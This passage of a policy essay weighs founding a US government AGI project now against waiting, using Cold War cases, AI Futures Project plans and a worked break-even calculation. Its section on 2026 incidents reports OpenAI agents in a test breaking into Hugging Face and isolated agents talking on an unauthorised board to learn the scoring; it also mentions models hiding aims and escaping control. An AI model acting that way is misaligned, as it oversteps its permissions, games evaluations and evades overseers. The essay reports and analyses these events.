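New intelligence quickly lowered the estimate of Soviet launchers. In June 1961 the official figure was 50 to 100, which a memo since published by the State Department called "probably too high". In September a new estimate, reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the figure to between 10 and 25. It concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. Air Force intelligence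 dissented and kept its figure at about 50. The true number was four, according to speakers at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a panel discussion among historians and a former CIA officer.

Fred Kaplan, a journalist on the panel who has written a history of nuclear strategy, said that the defence secretary and the head of the CIA understood by about March 1961 that any gap was in America's favour. Congress did not know about the spy planes that had supplied some of the evidence. Critics had accused President Eisenhower of neglecting the country's defence, and he could not rebut them without revealing how he knew they were wrong.

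Kaplan also described an earlier scare that continued after the forecast behind it was disproved. In the mid-1950s, analysts forecast 500 Soviet bombers. CIA economists then showed that Soviet factories could not be making nearly that many. Analysts who were sure that the Soviet Union wanted to attack concluded that it must be building missiles instead, and again forecast 500.

The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The White House had wanted 600, the Joint Chiefs of Staff 2,000 and Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear arm, 10,000. When President Kennedy asked Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, why he had chosen 1,000, McNamara said he could not get the chiefs to accept fewer. He was already cancelling a dozen of their other systems. The historian Tim Naftali told the panel that Kennedy also heard a more respectable argument, that the Soviet Union might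 begin a major programme at any time and be ahead in four years. But Naftali thought there were also "structures in place" that led the government to buy more missiles than the country needed.

John Prados, another historian at the JFK Library, said the better information led the government to cut back the Minuteman, and 1,000 missiles was fewer than the generals wanted. But the Air Force later fitted three warheads to each of 550 Minutemen, which by Kaplan's count gave the chiefs just over 2,000 warheads after all. The fear of future Soviet missiles had some basis, since the September estimate that ended the belief in a missile gap also predicted 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963.

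The government publicly abandoned the belief that had started the build-up. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced that American nuclear forces were stronger than Soviet ones, in a speech that Kennedy edited "line by line and number by number", according to Reeves in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*. The build-up continued anyway. Naftali thinks the speech made relations with the Soviet Union worse, because Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had relied on bluff to deter an American attack. When the bluff failed, Khrushchev put pressure on the United States around the world, which Naftali believes led to the Cuban missile crisis.

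Kennedy did not want so many missiles, but he had to bargain with his generals even though he knew the missile gap was a myth and had the authority to decide. In 1963 he asked several times for a study of how the myth had arisen, and Naftali suspects he wanted it to help him argue for buying fewer.

### Kennedy's offer to share the Moon

Kennedy came closer to changing the purpose of Apollo, the Moon-landing programme he founded to win a race. In *John F. Kennedy’s Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today* (2011), the historian John Logsdon explains that Kennedy entered office hoping to cooperate with the Soviet Union in space. In April 1961, Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth, and the world's reaction persuaded Kennedy that the United States had to compete. He still suggested a joint Moon mission to Khrushchev that June, but Khrushchev was not interested.

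The Soviet space programme was real, but the political situation then changed. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and they signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests in August 1963. In the United States, Eisenhower called the Moon race "nuts", scientists complained about the cost and Congress cut NASA's budget by 10 per cent. Kennedy ordered three major reviews of Apollo that year. The last considered whether to slow the programme down, keep the rocket but give up the Moon, or cancel everything.

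On 20 September 1963 Kennedy asked the United Nations why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition", and proposed a joint expedition. The speech provoked a backlash among his supporters in Congress, according to The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*. NASA seemed to be stalling, so on 12 November Kennedy ordered its head, James Webb, to take charge of planning for cooperation across the government. Kennedy was assassinated ten days later. The last review arrived a week after his death and recommended carrying on as before.

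Logsdon believes Kennedy was serious about the offer but would probably have accepted the review's advice to keep the programme. The Space Review's *Murdering Apollo* says we cannot know whether he would have slowed or cancelled it. President Johnson kept the goal and the deadline, and Apollo became a memorial to Kennedy. The stated purpose had shifted for about two months without any change in the work.

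This is still encouraging for anyone who hopes a project's motives will change. Within two and a half years of founding a project to beat a hostile power, a president publicly offered to share it, while the outcome of the race was still uncertain. But the change depended on him alone, and if a single order can turn a project towards cooperation, the next president can turn it back or fail to follow the order up.

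It is not entirely clear how much influence contractors had on Apollo. Logsdon describes a lasting coalition of NASA staff, aerospace companies and politicians from Texas to Florida, which was still able to resist President Obama's attempt to redirect the space programme in 2010. But NASA's budget began to fall after 1965, four years before the first landing, and the White House cancelled the last three planned missions in 1969 and 1970. The coalition could keep NASA going and resist a change of direction, but it could not keep spending at its original level.

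### Nixon and biological weapons

The clearest example of a government changing its conduct is President Nixon's decision in 1969 to end the American offensive biological weapons programme. The United States had started the programme during the Second World War, partly because it feared that Germany and Japan would use germ weapons, and had continued it for more than 20 years after both surrendered.

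According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird recommended a review of chemical and biological weapons in April 1969 because he expected criticism of the programmes. The National Security Council began the review on 28 May and submitted its report on 10 November. On 25 November Nixon ordered an end to the offensive biological programme but allowed research on defence against foreign biological weapons. The United States then destroyed its stocks of biological weapons.

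Nixon's government abandoned germ weapons because it had decided they were poor weapons to own, not because any intelligence report had shown that the enemy was harmless. Germ weapons were slow and unpredictable, nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and an American programme might encourage poorer countries to copy a cheap means of mass killing. Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation, which suggests that he was weighing one weapon's usefulness rather than giving up on arms competition in general.

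Nixon did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. In 1972 both countries signed a convention banning biological weapons, but Soviet officials assumed the Americans would cheat and went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history. If an American AI project really did slow down, Chinese officials might not believe it either unless they had a way to check.

### What separates the cases

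| Case | Change of purpose | Change of conduct | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | From deterring Germany to bombing Japan | None towards caution | Before the first test |
| Atomic control plan, 1946 | From monopoly to international control, on conditions | None | After the bombs fell on Japan |
| Missile gap | Officials admitted that the gap was false | Fewer missiles than the generals wanted, more than the White House wanted | Early in the build-up |
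| Apollo | From a race to a proposed joint mission | None | About a third of the way to the first landing |
| Biological weapons | From retaliation to defence only | The programme ended | More than 20 years after it began |

The best predictor of what happened seems to be how much the government still wanted the product once the original reason for it had gone. The atomic bomb could still be used against Japan, and Minuteman missiles would be useful if the Soviet Union caught up. Germ weapons offered little that nuclear weapons did not. In this respect, AGI would be much more like the bomb than like germ weapons. Even a president who had stopped worrying about China would want AGI's benefits for medicine, the economy and the armed forces, and would need a strong reason to delay them.

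Outside criticism, actual or expected, also led to reviews. Laird asked for his review because he expected critics, and Kennedy reviewed Apollo in response to public complaints about its cost. Hardly anyone outside the Manhattan Project knew enough about it to object. Secrecy therefore seems a more serious obstacle to changing a project's purpose than the money already spent, although public criticism of Apollo led to reviews without changing the project.

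Nixon's decision supports the claim that one project is easier to stop. He ended a whole class of weapons with one order, without having to persuade several competing companies. But his defence secretary had asked for the review that led to the order. When Kennedy wanted fewer missiles, the people who would operate them resisted. A single chain of command makes a stop order easier to carry out, but does much less to make a president willing to give it.

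### Why the cases do not give a frequency

Only one of the five cases, the biological weapons programme, ended in a clear and lasting move towards restraint. Five cases are too few to show how often motive changes succeed. Even if the five were a random sample from a long list of state projects, one success would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 70 per cent.

These five cases are not a random sample. Writers who warn about AI races remember the Manhattan Project and the missile gap because the beliefs behind them were false and the consequences were enormous. The joint Moon mission and the end of the biological programme are in the table because someone looked for counter-examples. Neither kind of selection would pick up a project that quietly shrank after officials lost interest in a rival. The cases also aren't independent, since all five come from one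 country in less than 30 years and Kennedy was responsible for much of two of them.

The count also depends on judgement. Someone who thinks McNamara's 1,000 missiles were a real cut from 2,000 would count two successes, and someone who thinks Kennedy would have carried out the Moon plan might count three. The cases are better evidence of how projects resist change than of how often they do.

### How an AI project would differ

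Officials running a project to beat China are unlikely to find that they have no rival, because Chinese models are only months behind. Intelligence might show that China was not racing to superintelligence, but the missile gap suggests that officials would then point to what China could do in a few years. The project's motive would more probably change because of evidence that AI itself was dangerous, and of the past cases, only the biological weapons decision resembles that.

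In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it almost certainly would not, and the work continued. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for a misaligned AI. Researchers have to study the behaviour of systems they have already built, so the evidence will often be ambiguous.

An AI system's own behavior, however, can show managers that it is dangerous. Groves could dismiss spies' reports about laboratories he had never seen, but managers would find it harder to dismiss an attack on their computers by their own model. OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that a vivid incident can change conduct quickly, at least for a while. But managers might still retrain the model until it passed its tests, or insist on certainty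 that a system was dangerous before they stopped. And a system capable of hiding its aims might never give them such a clear sign of danger.

Progress in AI is also more gradual. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes nuclear weapons as a binary technology, because a country either has them or does not. A country two years behind in AI would usually have slightly worse AI. If so, a project could pause after one model without losing everything, and it would have many chances to do so. But Apollo lost momentum once astronauts had landed, and AI may have no such endpoint, because each new model would be useful enough to justify building the next.

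The essay makes an exception for a sudden leap, in which an AI reaches some threshold and then rapidly improves itself. Winning the race would then matter a great deal, but the developers would have no time to correct the system before it became vastly more powerful. Any change of motive would have to come before the threshold, when the strongest evidence for it might not exist yet.

Speed could be the greatest difficulty even without a leap. Nixon took about seven months to decide after Laird's request, on a programme where a few months' delay mattered little. By Parekh's estimate, a pause of that length would last longer than the American lead over China. If the project kept training during the review, it might build the next generation of models before the president had read the report.

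A fast project would at least have less time to build up a coalition like Apollo's. But NASA started with almost nothing when it looked for people to build a Moon rocket, whereas the AI companies, chip designers and data-centre builders already exist and would have a stake in the project from the start.

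## Would a better-motivated project come later, and in time?

If a project founded to beat China would probably keep that purpose, the alternative is to wait for a better one. Waiting makes sense only if a government comes to want the better project in time to affect how people build AI. Several writers have described alternatives they would prefer, and their reasons differ a lot.

### What people are waiting for

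The most direct replacement would be an American project with a safer purpose. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) identifies four priorities and seven safety features that would reduce the risks if the US government took direct control of AGI development. A future government could quickly adopt a ready-made design like this. But adopting it wouldn't change officials' motives, and those who wanted to win could keep the features that suited them and drop any that slowed the project.

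Other candidates are international. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a proposed treaty under which countries would put off building superintelligence until they could do it safely. Because no government is close to signing the full treaty, the paper also sets out stages for reaching it.

Bringing in other countries does not by itself make a project less competitive. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes an alliance of democracies modelled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO countries would join. Other countries could share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own attempts to build it. The alliance would still be trying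 to beat China.

A third group wants public ownership to curb the power of AI companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman made this case on 30 October 2026 in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Some readers took it as a call for a bailout, so *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) explains that the owners should get nothing. He would use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. His main aim is to take a dangerous technology away from a few very rich people, and he doubts that outsiders can tell whether those people are building an "extinction machine" or committing fraud. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed something milder, a 50 per cent public stake in the large AI companies.

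Neither proposal would necessarily reduce racing. Under Sanders's plan, the companies would stay separate and the government would own half of each. It would gain little when one company took customers from another, so it might tell them all to slow down. But it would also receive half the profits from rapid growth. Some senior Trump officials have held preliminary talks with OpenAI, Anthropic and others about federal shares or profit-sharing. A government that came to depend on that income would have a new reason to resist a pause.

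Adam Thierer opposes all these ideas in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that officials would decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and that competition and innovation would suffer. He prefers broad taxes or general regulations. Someone who wants less racing may not mind slower innovation, at least for the most dangerous systems. Thierer's point about political control is a stronger objection, because an administration that owned the companies could push them to go faster.

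### Plans A to D

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, labels the government's options by letter. Marsh described these plans in 2025 in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a different version in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

| Plan | 2025 version | 2026 version |
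|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down, and each checks that the other complies | The same, in far more detail |
| B | The US government builds a lead of at least a year, spends it on alignment research and sabotages projects that won't cooperate | The United States spends its lead on safety and sabotages Chinese AI to avoid being overtaken |
| C | Companies race, but the leaders have some concern about alignment and try to buy time for it | The United States regulates its companies, but slows them by no more than its lead of a few months |
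| D | Companies race, and the leader is not worried about alignment | Companies race as fast as they can and work with the government to beat China |
| S | Not included | Governments shut AI development down |

A project now would look most like the 2025 version of Plan B, if its managers actually used their lead for safety. Marsh thinks Plan B is much better than C or D, which is a point in favour of early government involvement. But he thinks the risk of a takeover, by AI or by a small group of people, is at most about half as high under Plan A as under Plan B.

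In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a detailed Plan A in *AI 2040*, calling it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the method as slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the plan would begin:

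1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies can design or make AI chips, so the governments order them to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check.
2. They locate the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records help to trace the rest. The planners expect to find 98.5 per cent.
3. They move the chips into data centres that both countries can audit, and install devices that show what the computers are doing. These devices would take a year or two to prepare.

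In the scenario, all new training stops during this work. Technicians refit existing data centres so that they can run models for customers but can't train new ones. Kokotajlo says that without the new devices, inspectors could check by hand that the machines were off, although the lost business would be enormous. Training later resumes in the new data centres, under a limit on capability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries pause at the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to work on alignment.

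The pause can't safely last for ever. Astral Codex Ten notes that an arms treaty can collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did within about two years, and that a country could secretly train a dangerous system on its hidden 1.5 per cent of chips. The planners calculate that such training would take more than a decade.

Under Plan A, companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training models and each government would regulate its own companies, so there would be no centralised project. Kokotajlo thinks a monopoly would be terrible. People who reject a race-driven project because they fear losing control of AI may therefore do best to wait for a treaty rather than another project.

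China's participation matters because it would allow more time for alignment. Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year even with expert AI help, and calls three months plainly inadequate. An American project with a lead of three to six months could therefore be unable to stop for long enough, even with excellent motives. But his team puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at only 5 to 20 per cent, and he thinks the risk of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 per cent even if it happened.

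### Why motives might improve

Governments can change policy quickly. Aschenbrenner recalls that in early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. Aschenbrenner expects the response to AI to be similarly late and crude, but dramatic.

Kokotajlo is somewhat encouraged that the Trump administration, which had treated AI licensing as an outrage, restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. He had expected the leading company to capture the government, and now has slightly more hope that officials will restrain companies for good reasons. In the July interview, he also says Chinese leaders might come to want a deal, either because they start to take loss of control seriously or because they realise they won't catch up before superintelligence arrives.

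A new American president could also bring a different motive. In *AI 2040*, AI is the main issue in the 2028 election, and the winner has to choose among the plans. But a president elected to slow AI down might have only months to do it. The next president takes office on 20 January 2029, and Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He expects superintelligence fairly soon after that, and he thinks events will probably move a bit faster than in the scenario.

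### Did the incidents of 2026 change policy?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the kind of event that people had expected to change minds. In an August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the AI evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Kokotajlo called the incident worse misalignment than he had expected by that date.

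The attack led to action as well as talk, including OpenAI's pause in training and the White House accord. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). If a court agreed, companies would have a financial reason to contain their agents better.

But the federal response was milder than the June order against Anthropic's models. The White House asked only for voluntary commitments and still talked about winning. One incident was enough to put safety on the government's agenda, but there is little sign that it changed what the government wanted AI for.

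A worse incident might do more. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games in which players act as governments and companies during a crisis. In quite a few, the United States and China suddenly agreed to shut down AI development, but usually too late, for example after a superintelligent AI had escaped control. Players may be bolder than real presidents, so a real agreement could come even later, or never.

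### Why they might get worse

How a crisis affects the government's motives depends as much on the kind of crisis as on its size. Aschenbrenner thinks it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese spies in American AI companies will help trigger a government project. Congress would then found the project in anger at China, and the project's motive could be worse than if it were founded now. If an AI attacked its own developers, the resulting project would be more likely to be concerned with keeping AI under control. Someone who waits for a crisis to improve the government's motives can't choose which crisis comes first.

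A shorter American lead would have the same effect, because officials who expected China to overtake them within weeks would have little patience for safety work. A longer lead has a drawback too. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because the leading country can tell itself that things are fine. So if new restrictions on chips and smuggling lengthen the lead, an American safety project would have more time, but Washington might see less need for a treaty.

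The companies may also become too powerful to merge or restrain. Marsh expects them to be extremely powerful by the time anyone needs to verify an agreement, and to lobby hard against unplugging the chips that earn their revenue. Kokotajlo points out that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach $10 trillion a year in two years. He does not expect that, but even far slower growth would give the companies more money to influence Congress and leave more pension funds and customers dependent on them. Ackerman's plan to pay the owners nothing would then appeal more to the companies' critics but be much harder to carry out.

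### How much time is left?

The best recent evidence on the pace of AI development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

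The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

To illustrate how much the range matters, suppose that in November 2026 AI needed four more years (an invented figure) of progress at the 2024 and 2025 pace before it could do all AI research without people.

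| Pace compared with 2024–25 | Time needed | AI automates its own research in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3.6 years | June 2030 |
| 1.4 times | 2.9 years | September 2029 |
| 2 times | 2 years | November 2028 |
| 2.9 times | 1.4 years | March 2028 |
| 2 times at first, doubling every year | 1.3 years | February 2028 |

The next president would take office before that point only if the average pace stayed below about 1.8 times the old pace. METR's main estimate is slightly above that figure and its estimate for all companies is below it, so it is unclear whether the next administration would take office in time. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he says a naive extrapolation from METR's findings could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps making itself better at AI research, less than a year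 away.

The government would also need time to set up a better project. Aschenbrenner writes that Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, but the full American effort began only in December 1941. Leo Szilard, who drafted the warning, thought slow officials had delayed the project by at least a year. Kokotajlo estimates that even a crash programme would need six to 18 months to get Plan A's new data centres running. That delay would be tolerable under Plan A because training would stop first. It would be more dangerous in a merger if the companies kept training while officials argued about who would run the merged laboratory.

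Officials also cannot count on a clear signal that it is time to act. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR still could not say for certain almost four months later, even with unusually good access to the company. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

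### Is a government project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast offers a reason not to wait. He predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. "If the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better," he wrote, because officials would have a couple of years to improve security, learn about the technology and get a merged laboratory working. If they waited until AI was improving itself, they would have to do all this during an emergency.

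The answer depends heavily on what counts as a project. Aschenbrenner says the government need not literally nationalise AI companies, and that its relationship with them might resemble the one it has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He also expects the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. By December 2026 the government was already reviewing models and restricting their use, so the looser part of the forecast was coming true, but the laboratories had not merged. The forecast covers another two years.

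Davidson and Hadshar reject the premise because the government can be closely involved without a merger. Besides their economic arguments, they note that American law normally works against monopolies. They also suggest that the government could stop one company from pulling far ahead by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

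History does not show that important military technologies always end up in one government project. Modern armies depend on electricity, but governments mostly buy it and keep only the design of particular weapons secret. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misleading AI policy. The nuclear analogy is stronger for theft, because a spy could use stolen model weights directly, whereas learning how a power station works does not give a spy a bomber. But that is mainly an argument for better security, which does not require a merger.

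Even if its premise is true, the inevitability argument has another gap, because founding a project early doesn't guarantee influence over it. If the president founded a project to beat China, people with safer motives might have no influence over it, yet their support would still help it through Congress. They could instead oppose that project and prepare a better charter for the next opportunity. An early start is a good idea for them only if they would have real power over its terms or expect later founders to be worse.

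Davidson and Hadshar think that if one project would go well, several projects probably would too, since both depend on the government doing its job well. A government careful enough to run a safe central project in 2029 would probably also be able to regulate the companies. So if waiting does produce a better government, that government may have less need for a central project.

### Would a first project block a second?

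A fully centralised project now would absorb or close the other American developers, leaving nothing from which to build a second project. A later president who wanted a safer project would have to reform the existing one, and projects in the historical cases rarely changed their purpose. Looser government control would leave the companies separate, so a new project could still be built from them.

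The first project might also leave less time for a later one. If it sped up American development by a year and China kept pace, the later president would inherit the same lead with a year less before superintelligence. The staff would also be a problem, because researchers who had joined to beat China would be running the laboratory. Those who had refused to join might no longer be familiar with the most advanced models, because the project would have kept them secret.

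China's trust would probably suffer most. Marsh expects a deal struck after years of racing to be harder to verify because there will be more chips, China will make more of its own, and each side will have worse information about the other. Kokotajlo adds that smuggling can spoil a deal even when both sides want it, because a government that doesn't know where its own chips are can't prove it is complying. In his team's short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, negotiations fail because the United States won't let China check its compliance. Managers of a secret national project would have strong reasons to refuse inspections.

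A first project could help in some ways. Its officials would understand AI much better than most officials do now, its data centres would already be secure, and the government would know where many of the chips were. A credible American effort might also make China keener to negotiate, since the alternative would be losing the race. Marsh takes this possibility seriously but worries that the same effort would make the United States less willing to offer a deal. Trust is not always essential, either. Kokotajlo points out that the United States and the Soviet Union coordinated closely against Germany while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project.

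But the government could get most of these benefits without starting a race-driven project. Marsh recommends a joint congressional committee on AGI, more AI experts in the executive branch, a registry of AI chips and a tested kit for converting data centres so that they can't train models. A later safety project or a treaty could use all of these. He is much more wary of a law that would let the government pool the companies' chips to increase the American lead. Such a law might save a later project some time, but China could reasonably see it as the first step of a project to win the race.

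## Weighing a project now against waiting: a worked calculation

A government that founds a project now to beat China has to hope that the project's purpose improves later, while one that waits has to hope that a better-motivated project comes in time. Nobody can measure either chance, but simple arithmetic shows how likely a change of motive must be, given the chance of a better project later, for starting now to be the better bet.

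### One scale for both gambles

The calculation rates each outcome by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, such as humanity losing control of AI or a world war over AI. This is a better measure than months of pause, because a project could pause for longer than the companies would and still be more dangerous, for example if it provoked China into attacking it.

Suppose the government starts now. Let q be the chance that the project's motive changes in time to affect how it handles dangerous systems, g the value if the motive changes, and b the value if it doesn't. Starting now is worth:

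q·g + (1 − q)·b

If the government waits, let r be the chance that a better-motivated project comes in time, G the value of that project, and s the value if none comes. Waiting is worth:

r·G + (1 − r)·s

A project that reforms is probably worth less than one that had the right purpose from the start, so g should usually be lower than G.

The value s is an average over everything else that could happen. If strong regulation of companies is worth 0.75, weak regulation is worth 0.45, and the two are equally likely, s is 0.60. A full estimate would also include the chance that the government waits and then founds a race-driven project anyway.

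Call the value of waiting W. Starting now is worth b + q(g − b), which equals W when q reaches the break-even chance:

q* = (W − b) / (g − b)

The numerator of q* is how much better waiting is than a project whose motive never changes, and the denominator is how much a change of motive would improve that project. Starting now is the better bet if q is higher than q*.

If q* is above 1, waiting is better even if the project is certain to change its motive, and if q* is below 0, starting now is better even if the motive never changes. In either case, there is no point arguing about q, because no possible value would change the choice.

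### Two worked cases

These figures are illustrations, not estimates.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| b: project now, motive never changes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| g: project now, motive changes in time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| G: better project later | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| s: no better project comes | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| r: chance that a better project comes in time | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| W: value of waiting | 0.675 | 0.535 |
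| q*: break-even chance of a motive change | 70% | 14% |

In the first case, waiting is worth 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.675. That is 0.175 more than an unreformed project is worth, and a change of motive would add 0.25 to that project's value, so q* is 0.175 / 0.25, or 70 per cent. In the second case, a better project is less likely and the companies are no safer than an unreformed project. Waiting is worth only 0.035 more than that project, so a 14 per cent chance of a change of motive is enough to justify starting now.

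The first case optimistically assumes that a later project would keep its good motive. A project founded out of fear of losing control could turn into a race under a new president. If there is a 20 per cent chance of this, and the project would then be worth only b, its expected value falls from 0.85 to 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.78. This reduces the value of waiting to 0.654 and q* to about 62 per cent. The same correction to the second case lowers q* from 14 to 11 per cent.

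Someone who can't decide between the two original cases can give them equal weight. The average value of waiting is then 0.605, so starting now would need a 42 per cent chance of a motive change to match it. The historical cases can't show whether the true chance is above or below that.

One argument for waiting leaves out most of this arithmetic and compares q directly with r. It holds that a race-driven project must be less likely to change its motive (q) than a later project is to have a better motive from the outset (r). Comparing only these two chances is correct only if a reformed project is as good as a better later one (g = G) and having no better project is as bad as having an unreformed one (s = b).

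If G in the first case is lowered to 0.75, to match g, the chance of a better project is still 30 per cent, but q* is 58 per cent, because the companies are safer than an unreformed project. If the companies were much more dangerous, with s at 0.40, q* would be only 2 per cent. So the argument can overstate the case for either side, depending on how well the companies would behave without a project.

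### Which figures matter most

The table shows how q* moves from its starting value of 70 per cent in the first case when one input changes by 0.1 and the others stay the same.

| Input | q* if the input is 0.1 lower | q* if the input is 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| r: chance of a better project | 60% | 80% |
| G: value of a better project | 58% | 82% |
| b: value of an unreformed project | 79% | 50% |
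| s: value if no better project comes | 42% | 98% |
| g: value of a reformed project | 117% | 50% |

Changing s moves the break-even point nearly three times as far as changing r by the same amount, though arguments about founding motives are mostly about q and r. If the government could regulate companies well enough to raise s from 0.60 to 0.70, a project now would break even only if it were almost certain to reform.

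People also disagree widely about s. Davidson and Hadshar think regulating the harmful effects of racing between American companies is fairly feasible, and they expect competition over safety to offset some of the remaining harm. They accept that they could be wrong, since good regulation is hard, especially in a new field. The commenter who compared AGI projects to draws from an urn expected regulation to go poorly. Astral Codex Ten is even more pessimistic about the present course, and says a fast, uncontrolled intelligence explosion would probably end in "oligarchy or extinction".

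People also disagree widely about r. The AI Futures Project gives Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance, which would make r low, although a better American project could come without a treaty. Supporters of an early start add that a company might build AGI before the political mood changes. If everything else is as in the first case, q* is 50 per cent when r is 0.1 and 90 per cent when r is 0.5.

Delay could also make a better project less valuable. The longer the government leaves security to companies, the more capable their poorly protected models become. If China stole the best of them, a later project would start with almost no lead. Lowering G from 0.85 to 0.75 for this reason reduces q* to 58 per cent. The government could avoid much of that loss by imposing strict security on the companies while it waited.

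G is less disputed, since even Davidson and Hadshar see great value in a well-designed project. Kokotajlo's estimate of the risk under Plan A happens to match a G of 0.85, though Plan A would keep several companies.

The gap between g and b depends on how much a project's motive affects its conduct. If the American lead were so short that any project would have to race, g might be only 0.55. The formula would then give a q* of 350 per cent, leaving only the question of whether an unreformed project was better than waiting. Someone who thinks incentives matter far more than purpose therefore has little reason to support a project now in the hope that its purpose will change.

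### Comparisons that mislead

The alternative to starting now is waiting, which includes the chance of a better project later as well as the current race between companies. Suppose weakly regulated companies are worth 0.45, and that this is also the value of waiting if no better project comes. An unreformed project worth 0.50 is an improvement on 0.45, so comparing only those two would favour starting at once. But a 30 per cent chance of a later project worth 0.85 raises the value of waiting to 0.57. Starting now would then need a 28 per cent chance of a motive change to match it.

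Opponents can make the reverse mistake by comparing a project now with a good later one, as though waiting guaranteed that the later one would be good. That sets r at 1 and makes waiting worth 0.85, which puts q* at 140 per cent, so no early project could be worth starting.

The chance of a motive change also depends on how the project begins. Suppose a project with outside oversight and a strong head of safety would have an 80 per cent chance of changing its motive, while a secret one run by people who want to win would have a 10 per cent chance. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the founders accept the first design, the overall chance of a change, q, is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24 per cent. A supporter picturing the first design would think the project clears the 70 per cent threshold, but the one Congress is likely to approve would fall far short. In the second case, the supporter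 would be too optimistic but still right to start now, because 24 per cent is above the 14 per cent threshold.

The probabilities q and r are also not independent. A frightening accident could persuade the managers of an existing project to change course, but it could also persuade a government without a project to found a good one. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of such an accident. It would reform an existing project half the time and lead to a better new project three-quarters of the time, and neither change would happen without it. That makes q 20 per cent and r 30 per cent. If the chance of an accident doubles to 80 per cent, q rises to 40 per cent, but r rises to 60 per cent and q* rises from 70 to 100 per cent. Expecting an accident is therefore not enough to justify starting early. A supporter also has to show that an existing project would respond much better to the accident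 than a government without one, perhaps because the project's officials would see the evidence themselves.

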